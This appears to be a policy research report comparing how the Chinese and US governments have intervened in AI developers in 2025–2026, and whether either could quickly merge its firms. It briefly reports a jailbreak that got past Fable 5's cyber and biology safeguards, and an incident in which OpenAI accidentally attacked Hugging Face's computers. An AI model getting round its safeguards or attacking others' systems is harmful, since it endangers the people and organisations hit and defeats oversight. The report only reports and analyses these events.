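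DeepSeek's next flagship model, V4, appeared in April 2026 and runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). V4 came out about 15 months after R1. The legal scholar Angela Zhang writes in The Wire China that DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei on V4 and reportedly adapted it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Neither account establishes that DeepSeek also trained V4 on Huawei chips. American chip restrictions were also pushing the company toward Huawei, so official pressure may explain only part of the shift.

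DeepSeek seems to have cooperated throughout. The hardware and the software written for it delayed the company, and a more forceful order would not have fixed either. A merged national project would face the same problem on a larger scale if it had to move several developers' work onto domestic chips.

### The sale of Manus

Manus announced on December 29, 2025 that it was joining Meta, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. Ten days later, on January 8, China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026). The state planner and the antitrust agency also examined the deal, but the parties completed the sale anyway. In March, officials stopped the two founders from leaving the country. They prohibited the acquisition on April 27, 119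 days after Manus's announcement.

The delay may partly reflect officials' inexperience. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the prohibition as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under the country's 2021 investment-review rules. Officials could presumably act faster a second time.

Many observers doubted that the order would have much practical effect. Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. This person expected the order to be mainly a warning to others and leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and President Trump.

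The companies still unwound the deal. By June the original investors, including the internet company Tencent, were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The Standard's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reports that Manus said on August 11 it would operate independently again and delete some of the data users had generated since the day the sale was announced. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) confirms that Tencent and other original shareholders were the buyers. In October, Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) called the company's attempt to find opportunities outside China a failure.

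The case took 225 days from announcement to separation, including 106 days after the order. Private investors provided the money and did most of the work.

The count would be longer if it started when Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Manus did this before it agreed to the sale, and officials did not prevent it. Other companies may have left, or sold technology abroad, without any government reaction. A list of interventions leaves out the times when officials noticed too late or decided not to act, so it makes the government look faster than it is.

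### The export list of October 2026

The July 2026 talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai covered funding as well as overseas access. By then the government was revising its catalog of controlled technologies. According to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster said the revision began in the first half of the year and that ministries had consulted companies and research institutions.

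The ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of China's technology export catalog on October 16. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six outright bans and 17 license requirements among the AI entries in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

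The bans cover, for example, models that a company offers as a service after training them on what Chinese law calls core data, and automated tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure. For large models in general, a developer would need a license to export core technology, such as weights and source code, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, a count of the basic calculations in training.
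- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) applies these conditions to existing models, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI. No released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Four models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, but no DeepSeek model did. The ranking condition is the least clear, because the draft names no ranking body and a place in the top ten on a single measure, such as safety or volume of use, might be enough.

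The exemptions are wide. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through apps, websites or online services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, but if a Chinese company owns the infrastructure, it might get a license automatically. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication is exempt.

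The draft limits what can leave the country but does not restrict what a developer may train at home, so a company planning a larger training run would not need permission under it.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the final catalog comes into force, exporters must register any transfer of a listed technology with the commerce ministry beforehand, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalog revision with such an interim system and thinks the ministry wants better data before deciding what to license. The requirement also applies when control of Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, as it did when Manus was sold. Registration is mainly a form of reporting, the lowest rung on the ladder of state control.

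DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, had completed registration and the procedures for overseas use by October 22, according to the account linked to the state broadcaster. Six days would be fast for a license, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that registration is not a license. The account was also trying to reassure companies that business would continue as usual. The approvals are better evidence that officials wanted to keep exports moving than of how they would treat a model they feared.

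China has updated the same catalog quickly before. On August 28, 2020, it added personalized recommendation technology, 22 days after President Trump signed an order against ByteDance's video app TikTok. ByteDance would then have needed a license to sell the technology to an American buyer, and the sale Trump wanted did not go through that year.

### Models with less cyber ability

In November 2026 several Chinese developers released models they had deliberately made worse at attacking computer systems. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the reporters Ding and Anderson. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model so users could not download and modify the full version.

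These changes came within about a month of the draft ban on exporting offensive cyber tools. They look like the result of a directing order, though there was no such order. A company that wants to sell a model abroad has a reason to remove whatever might put the model on the prohibited list, so officials do not need to tell it which data to leave out of training. In early November the state planner also said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

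The companies had other reasons, though. Ding and Anderson report that the security firm CrowdStrike had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, and that American developers had been limiting access to their most capable cyber models for months. Z.ai had carried out security reviews before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared. The government probably sped up a change that some developers were already making.

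A request to remove a capability is also easier to comply with than most, because removal takes little computing time and spares the company some embarrassment. A company would react very differently to an instruction to hand a model to a competitor.

### The cases compared

The lag in this table is the time from the trigger to the first official step, which usually comes well before the government gets what it wants.

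| Case | Trigger | First official step | Lag | What the company did | Kind of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's technology | Trump's order, August 6, 2020 | New catalog entry, August 28 | 22 days | Did not complete a sale that year | Stop |
| Ant Group | Ma's speech, October 24, 2020 | Summons, November 2 | 9 days | Dropped the listing at once; restructured by 2023 | Stop, then direct |
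| Didi | New York listing, June 30, 2021 | Review and ban on new users, July 2 | 2 days | Left New York in June 2022 | Stop |
| DeepSeek, travel | R1 release, January 2025 | Unpublished; press reports by March | Under 2 months | Parent reportedly held passports | Stop |
| DeepSeek, chips | R1 release, January 2025 | Unpublished encouragement | Unknown | Failed to train on Huawei chips; V4 ran on them in April 2026 | Direct |
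| Manus | Sale announced, December 29, 2025 | Assessment announced, January 8 | 10 days | Separated from Meta by August | Stop |
| Export registration | No single event | In force October 16, 2026 | Unknown | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within 6 days | Report |
| Cyber ability | Draft ban, October 16, 2026 | The draft itself | None | Three developers changed or withheld models by mid-November | Direct, by signal |

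The "kind of order" column has no entry for a merger. Orders to stop an activity came quickly regardless of industry, while the two clear attempts to change how a company worked, at Ant and at DeepSeek, took more than a year.

### State money

The government has also been buying shares in AI companies, mainly through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) from the third phase of the state semiconductor fund.

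In 2026, DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* reports that it raised more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion, though Reuters could not verify the account. Most investors had to invest through a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages. They got no voting rights and may not sell for five years. The only exception was the national AI fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly, has voting rights and can sell at any time.

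A second, larger round followed in November. One unconfirmed figure puts state-backed investors at about 2 percent of the first round and 27 percent of the second. The Information obtained details of the second round, but its summary gives no percentage for state-backed investors.

Company registration records allow a partial check of the state's share. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the state operator China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, which belongs to a state conglomerate, each supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, so at least 15 percent came from state-linked investors. China Telecom, which also took part, and smaller state investors would have to account for the rest of the state's share. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied more, about 9.6 percent.

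The second round's investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so even 27 percent of the round would be less than 5 percent of the company. DeepSeek's valuation after the round was about 615 billion yuan, roughly ten times the national AI fund's starting capital, so the fund could not buy control at that price.

Liang's reported 67.4 percent matters more for consolidation because Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to approve a merger. Liang could therefore approve or block one alone. Officials who wanted DeepSeek in a national project would have to persuade or intimidate him.

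Zhang argues in The Wire China that the state invests in companies to coordinate them. On her account, a stake in DeepSeek helps keep its models compatible with Chinese chips, which creates demand for the chips and draws other developers to them. She compares the government to the operator of a digital platform, which attracts firms with subsidies, governs their dealings with each other and makes it hard for them to leave.

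Younger companies depend on public money much more than DeepSeek does. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90 percent of the capital commitments that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. Officials could make a company's next round of funding depend on cooperation with a rival. But the money reaches companies through national funds, local funds, state-owned enterprises and private managers, which have different interests and do not vote together.

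### Could Beijing merge its developers quickly?

No public evidence shows that the Chinese government has ever merged rival private AI developers. In one of the closest cases, the antitrust regulator blocked a merger in July 2021 between Huya and Douyu, two Tencent-backed game-streaming companies, because it would have reduced competition. In another, the state-owned group China Minmetals disclosed a plan in September 2021 to combine its rare-earth business with those of other state-controlled owners, and the merged company opened that December. So the government can merge mining and refining businesses in about three months when it already owns them.

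In a crisis, officials can within days stop a company from selling to foreigners, listing abroad or releasing a model, which leaves its founder little to gain by resisting. They would also have to persuade fewer people than the number of developers suggests, because a few large shareholders could influence several developers. Zhang notes that Alibaba has reportedly invested in most of the leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, partly by giving them credits for its own cloud. Tencent is now one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors.

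Compute might be the easiest resource to pool. The Cairo Review describes a push for centrally owned state enterprises to expand their computing capacity. It also cites language in the current five-year plan about national monitoring and dispatch of compute. State telecom operators already run many data centers. With a national dispatch system, officials could assign a large block of capacity to one developer without changing who owns any company.

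Against this, The Cairo Review argues that Beijing would steer before it seized. Chinese leaders have promised to support both public and private business, a commitment that the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 repeated. The essay expects them to surround developers with state compute, standards and procurement, and to leave ownership alone. It lists several situations that might change their minds:

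- An indispensable developer refuses official guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious cyber, biological or political incident.
- China faces a war, an acute crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its supply of compute.
- American developers cross a dangerous threshold while Chinese firms follow interests of their own.
- Developers come to rely on foreign data centers or foreign capital that officials cannot control.

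The Cairo Review argues that the government would tighten licensing, mandate access and issue direct instructions before any takeover. It also finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry. If that is right, officials have fewer working relationships inside the companies than their formal powers suggest.

Local governments are another obstacle to merging AI companies into a single project. The Carnegie Endowment describes how provinces and cities compete to become national centers for AI, offering research parks and subsidies to attract companies. Anhui province has promised the winners of an AI contest subsidies worth millions of dollars if they move their projects there. Cheng and Lim find that local officials use such incentives to carry out national goals, so this competition serves Beijing in ordinary times, but it would complicate a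 merger. DeepSeek is in Hangzhou, MiniMax in Shanghai, Tencent in Shenzhen, and Moonshot and Z.ai in Beijing. A single project would take a prized company and its taxes away from most of these cities.

Mayors cannot veto a Politburo decision, and the Party decides their careers, so they would probably give way in an emergency. But they could still argue over which data centers to use and who pays for them, and even a few weeks of delay would matter in a fast takeoff.

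The risk of losing talent is harder for officials to overcome by force. Chinese policy documents emphasize pay, access to compute and freedom to move between companies and institutes. The Cairo Review interprets this as a sign that leaders know they cannot manage frontier AI by command alone. The most capable researchers have the most choice about where to work, at least inside the country.

The Chinese evidence therefore supports claim (a) strongly for stopping companies' activities but only weakly for merging companies. In an emergency, the leadership could probably announce a combined project within weeks and give it a lot of compute soon afterwards. A working merger of research teams would likely take many months. Separating Manus from Meta took 106 days after the order, even though Manus was a single small company with willing buyers. Moving DeepSeek to other chips took more than a year.

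### When the leadership tightens control

Whether Chinese leaders would want a merger may depend on how well they think China is doing. The Carnegie Endowment divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods and finds that leaders relax the rules and use technology for growth when they feel technologically weak, then tighten control when they feel strong.

| Period | How leaders saw China's position | What the government did |
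|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in important areas | Ant, Didi, a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba, rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer rules and a larger role for the state planner |
| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Faster adoption, with the balance between growth and control unsettled |

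For most of this period, China's economy and its leaders' confidence in Chinese developers rose and fell together. Output grew 8.4 percent in 2021, when the economy was strong enough for the government to hurt profitable companies, and 3.1 percent in 2022, when it was not. Since 2025, leaders have trusted developers more but the economy has been weak, which the Carnegie Endowment says makes Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

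Events in 2026 fit the pattern fairly well. Chinese developers narrowed the American lead over the summer, and the export list followed in October, but other explanations also fit the dates. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted by KSAT, sees the list as a response to Western restrictions on key technologies, and the United States had limited foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. Four periods are also a small sample, and the same leader has been in power throughout.

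If the pattern holds, it weakens claim (a). An American breakthrough is the event most likely to make a quick merger seem necessary. But when Chinese leaders last decided they had fallen behind, after ChatGPT, they gave their companies more freedom.

However, a government can relax rules and pool resources at the same time. In 2023, when regulators softened the rules for generative AI, Beijing's city government called for pooling and managing compute across several clouds. ChatGPT was also mainly a commercial shock and gave the United States no new weapon. China's leaders might behave quite differently if they believed an American model could disable their defenses, and no event since 2020 has tested this.

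### What Beijing wants from AI

Outside observers disagree about whether China's government regards human-level AI as the decisive prize or mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices. The first goal would give it a strong reason to pool its best researchers and chips, while many competing suppliers would better serve the second.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities like a human's, has become a top priority. It traces the idea from the 2017 national AI plan, which included research on "general" AI models, to an institute for general AI that opened in Beijing in 2020 and then to plans in several provinces. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI, and that August the State Council's "AI+" plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The paper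 presents spreading AI through the economy and pursuing AGI as parts of one strategy.

The Cairo Review reads the same "AI+" program as a sign that Beijing wants broad use of AI across industry and public services. It describes Chinese AI as part of an industrial policy for growth, unlike the old strategic weapons programs. The Carnegie Endowment gives this view some support, saying that until about 2020 leaders thought of AI mostly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition. The Jamestown Foundation itself acknowledges that commentators have often taken Beijing to be focused on applications.

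Part of the dispute is over the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI, including today's chatbots. Several of the documents that the Jamestown Foundation cites refer to general large models or agents, which fits either meaning. The institute in Beijing is firmer evidence because its task is to build agents with human-like cognitive abilities. But it is one research institute, and the leading Chinese models come from companies.

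Those companies openly pursue AGI. Liang told investors before DeepSeek's first funding round that he put AGI research ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder, and Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The government can therefore benefit from a race toward AGI without organizing one. Even in the system the Jamestown Foundation describes, the state builds computing centers and sets standards while separate companies make the models. If Chinese leaders want AGI, they have so far chosen to pursue it through competing firms.

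## How the United States government has acted on AI firms

American officials intervened in the AI industry at least nine times between August 2025 and December 2026. Their fastest order cut off a model the same evening, and their slowest came about eighteen months after they left a gap in their own rules. None of the interventions merged two developers, and only one was clearly a response to something Chinese companies had done.

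### The stake in Intel

Intel makes processors and does not train frontier models, so its case is indirect evidence of how the government would treat an AI developer. On August 7, 2025, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign because of his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met the president four days later. On August 22, 15 days after the demand, Intel agreed to let the government take a 9.9 percent stake in the company.

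The government paid for the shares with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel, so officials did not have to ask Congress for anything. About $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips.

The stake gives officials little say in how Intel is run. The government has no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, for another 5 percent, but it can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrants discourage a sale of the factories but do not let officials decide what the factories make. A Chinese golden share is a tenth of the size but gives the state more control, because it comes with a director and a veto.

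Intel was also an easy target because it was losing money and waiting for grants that the government controlled. Anthropic and OpenAI have had no trouble finding private investors, so officials could not buy into them as cheaply or quickly.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude was already running in classified government systems when the dispute began, The Cairo Review notes. Contract talks broke down over Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the afternoon of February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or declare it a supply-chain risk if Amodei refused.

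Amodei refused and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. On the day the deadline expired, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

The Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act. An order under it would have required Anthropic's engineers to deliver something they objected to, while excluding the company only required officials to change what they bought. OpenAI's agreement also made the exclusion easier. A government that can buy from a rival has little reason to seize the company that refused. It would have more reason if only one developer had a model that the military could not do without, and The Cairo Review expects the state to respond more forcefully in that case.

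The exclusion may not have been complete even within the Defense Department, part of which had declared Anthropic a risk. According to The Cairo Review, reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), another part of the department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The essay also says that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency.

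Anthropic's lawsuits were slow by the standards of a fast takeoff, and a company that wins such a case can still lose the government as a customer for half a year. A judge had thrown out the Pentagon's directive by the start of July, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The California judgment of August 27 came 181 days after the president's order, and the contrary judgment in Washington 210 days after it. The Pentagon had given its own offices about as long to remove the software.

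### Eighteen days without Fable

Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic had offered it only to selected organizations, mostly ones responsible for critical software. In early June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the general public that passes questions on cybersecurity and biology to an older model.

Amazon then told the government about a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and sells its models to cloud customers. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies may become something like regulators, because they see how customers use the models and can take concerns directly to senior officials.

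The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, and his published log shows that the model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026).

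Officials had probably known about the jailbreak for only a few days. Fable came out in June, so at most 11 days passed between its release and the letter.

Anthropic disputed the danger. It said that officials had described the evidence only verbally, that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. The Cairo Review says officials might also have had secret information that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but that this was probably not the main reason.

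On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos again, and on June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Officials had used a stop order to gain a modest ability to direct the company. But Anthropic agreed to discuss standards, and nothing in Lutnick's published remarks gives the government a veto over the next model.

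The order also changed a competitor's behavior. On June 26, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the administration had approved. Officials had requested this but had not ordered it. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the normal way to release models.

A similar letter might do less damage next time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider controls for checking their users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey an order about foreigners and keep serving Americans.

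### Voluntary tests and the September accord

President Trump issued his executive order on frontier models in the same month as the Fable letter, but participation is voluntary. The White House withdrew a first version in late May and issued a slightly different one soon afterwards, which The Cairo Review takes as a sign of disagreement inside the administration. The order rejects licensing and instead invites developers to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release, under confidentiality rules, so that officials can run classified tests.

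Several developers had already agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models. The department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic, then took the page down. The Cairo Review reports that many executives now believe officials expect early access to models whether or not the law requires it. They had good reason to believe this after the Fable letter, because officials had shown that they could remove a model that was already released.

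On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

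Several pressures led to the accord. In July, OpenAI accidentally attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei called for more government authority over the most advanced systems. Voters had also been growing uneasy about AI for months. An accord that companies sign in front of cameras is a quick way to respond to all of these pressures.

The companies got their first deadlines at a meeting on December 3, 65 days after signing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the following dates:

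- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for making sure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it complies with the accord.

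The accord changes how companies organize themselves, so it is a mild form of direction. But the companies hire the auditors, and their own directors judge the results. None of the published deadlines requires a company to show an unreleased model to a government employee.

On October 4 President Trump created an AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers to call AI "super intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its report is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

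The Justice Department then set up its own task force in a memorandum dated October 13 and announced it on November 5. The task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI, including misuse by foreign states and criminal organizations, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Neither task force adds to the orders officials can give developers, but the two may still shorten the American response lag. In June, according to The Cairo Review, cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised a decision because nobody knew who had the authority to make it. In a new emergency, the intelligence director could bring the president a single proposal. Any resulting order would still be subject to the courts and depend on engineers to carry it out.

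### The November rule on rented chips

American export rules have long kept the most advanced AI chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that would have restricted some of this business. BIS did not replace the rule for about eighteen months.

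The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure of computing power combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach the limit, while frontier developers train on many thousands of chips.

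National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed in a data center. The center must get permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit. Centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

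BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. So the White House and the Treasury were directly using a Commerce Department power, six weeks after the president created a task force to coordinate AI policy.

The rule could slow some Chinese developers considerably. According to VOA, Z.ai's next flagship model, planned for November, might slip into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. These accounts come from unnamed people, and companies that want licenses have a reason to exaggerate the harm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expects the American lead to widen in the near term, but he thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

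American officials wrote the rule to slow Chinese developers down, but it might also make a merger of those developers more likely. The Cairo Review lists developers' reliance on foreign data centers and sanctions that threaten access to compute among the conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures. A developer that loses rented chips in Malaysia has to look for others at home, where state telecom operators own much of the capacity, so the rule may leave Chinese developers more dependent on their government.

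### Proposals for public ownership

On June 5, 2026, a week before the Fable letter, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He called the idea "a partnership in this revolution". Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for public ownership a few days earlier, and his bill would give the public a 50 percent share.

Domestic politics explains both proposals well. Lichtenberg describes growing anger among the president's supporters at AI companies over copyright, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few executives. Republican lawmakers had tried several times to restrict the industry, but the White House had turned them down. A public stake would let the president side with those supporters without regulating the companies.

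Proposed legislation has also mentioned nationalization. The Cairo Review quotes the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" from a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn. The wording goes back to the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Their bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and suggest to Congress how the government could prevent or manage superintelligence, with nationalization as one option. The bill would not authorize the takeover of any company, and The Cairo Review reasonably calls the phrase an early sign of contingency planning.

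People who want public ownership usually give two reasons. One is that everyone should share in the profits of a technology that may replace much of their work. The other is that private managers should not decide alone what happens to systems that could break into power grids or help someone make a biological weapon. The developers have partly conceded the second point. As The Cairo Review argues, a company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to sell has accepted that the model is not an ordinary product.

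Opponents of public ownership reply that regulation could deal with the danger and taxes could share the profits. They also worry about the government owning companies it is supposed to regulate, since it would lose money whenever it delayed a release. The Pentagon dispute gives them a stronger argument. Because the government did not own Anthropic, the company could refuse to let officials use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. People who trust the government more than the executives will see that refusal as a problem that public ownership would solve.

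Cost is another obstacle. Ghaffary and Eastland report that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest private funding round. At that price, half of the company would have cost about $480 billion, more than fifty times what the government paid for its share of Intel. Congress could try to obtain shares without paying, perhaps through a tax, but the owners would certainly argue in court that this was a taking.

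The government could take large stakes in AI developers before it has any control over them. The Intel deal gave it nearly a tenth of the company but almost no say in running it. In his June remarks, the president did not mention board seats or votes on what the developers train.

### How many actions answered China

The table groups the nine interventions by their apparent trigger. The lag is the time from that trigger to the government's first formal step.

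| Case | Trigger | First step | Lag | What the companies did | Kind of order | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | Trump's demand that Tan resign, August 7, 2025 | Share agreement, August 22 | 15 days | Issued shares | None; passive ownership | Politics |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Hegseth's ultimatum, February 24, 2026 | Trump's order, February 27 | 3 days | Anthropic refused and sued | Stop, after an attempt to direct | Contract dispute |
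| Early access to models | Abilities of Mythos, spring 2026 | Executive order, about June | Weeks | Developers mostly cooperated | Test, by consent | Domestic advance in AI |
| Fable and Mythos | Report of a jailbreak, June 2026 | Letter, June 12 | 11 days at most | Anthropic cut off all users that evening | Stop, then direct | Domestic incident |
| GPT-5.6 | Abilities of the model | Request, by June 26 | Before general release | OpenAI limited the release | Stop, by request | Domestic advance in AI |
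| Accord | Incidents and public pressure, summer 2026 | Signing, September 29 | Weeks to months | Six companies signed | Direct, by consent | Domestic incident and politics |
| Super Intelligence Force | Accord, September 29 | Announcement, October 4 | 5 days | Nothing required | None | Politics |
| Justice Department task force | President's policy on AI leadership | Memorandum, October 13 | Unclear | Nothing required | None | Politics and law enforcement |
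| Rule on rented chips | Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | Release of the rule, mid-November | About 18 months after the earlier rule's suspension | Data centers must seek licenses | Stop | Chinese conduct |

One of the nine actions was a response to Chinese conduct. A generous count would raise that to three by adding the Intel stake, because Tan's Chinese investments started the affair, and the Justice Department's task force, because foreign states are among its targets. None of the nine was a response to a decision by the Chinese government to take more control of its own developers. The November rule came a month after China's draft export list, but lawyers had long expected the rule, and officials presented it as a way to close a loophole.

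The one action aimed at China restricted Chinese developers' access to chips but did not restrict American developers. Export controls are American officials' strongest tool against China, and officials would probably use them again if they learned that Beijing was pooling its compute, because stopping exports is quick and does not require any American developer to give up its independence.

Rivalry with China may protect American developers from their own government. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable, he said the work with Anthropic would strengthen America's leadership in AI. An official who fears losing that lead has reason to get the best American model back on the market and to avoid a takeover that would drive away the researchers who built it.

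This record is a weak test of claim (b), however, because there has been no Chinese consolidation for Washington to respond to. The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could push Washington toward much closer control: a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough; a model with recognizably dangerous abilities; a major development that officials learn about too late; and military dependence on frontier models. Mythos was an early case of a model with such abilities, and the NSA's reported use of it points toward military dependence. All the American evidence so far comes from these domestic triggers. It shows that officials do not need a Chinese move to act, but how they would respond to one is still unknown.

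### Soft nationalization and the staged account

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the American government would gain control over AI developers piece by piece. They expected officials to want a say in advanced AI as it became more important to national security. But a complete takeover would be expensive and legally difficult, and it could slow the companies on which the American lead depends. Officials would therefore combine smaller measures, such as security requirements, oversight of management, public investment and limits on who may use a model, and add to them as the stakes rose.

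The government has since used most of these measures in some form and has not taken over any developer. This supports the main prediction, because some writers in 2024 expected a crash project like the Manhattan Project.

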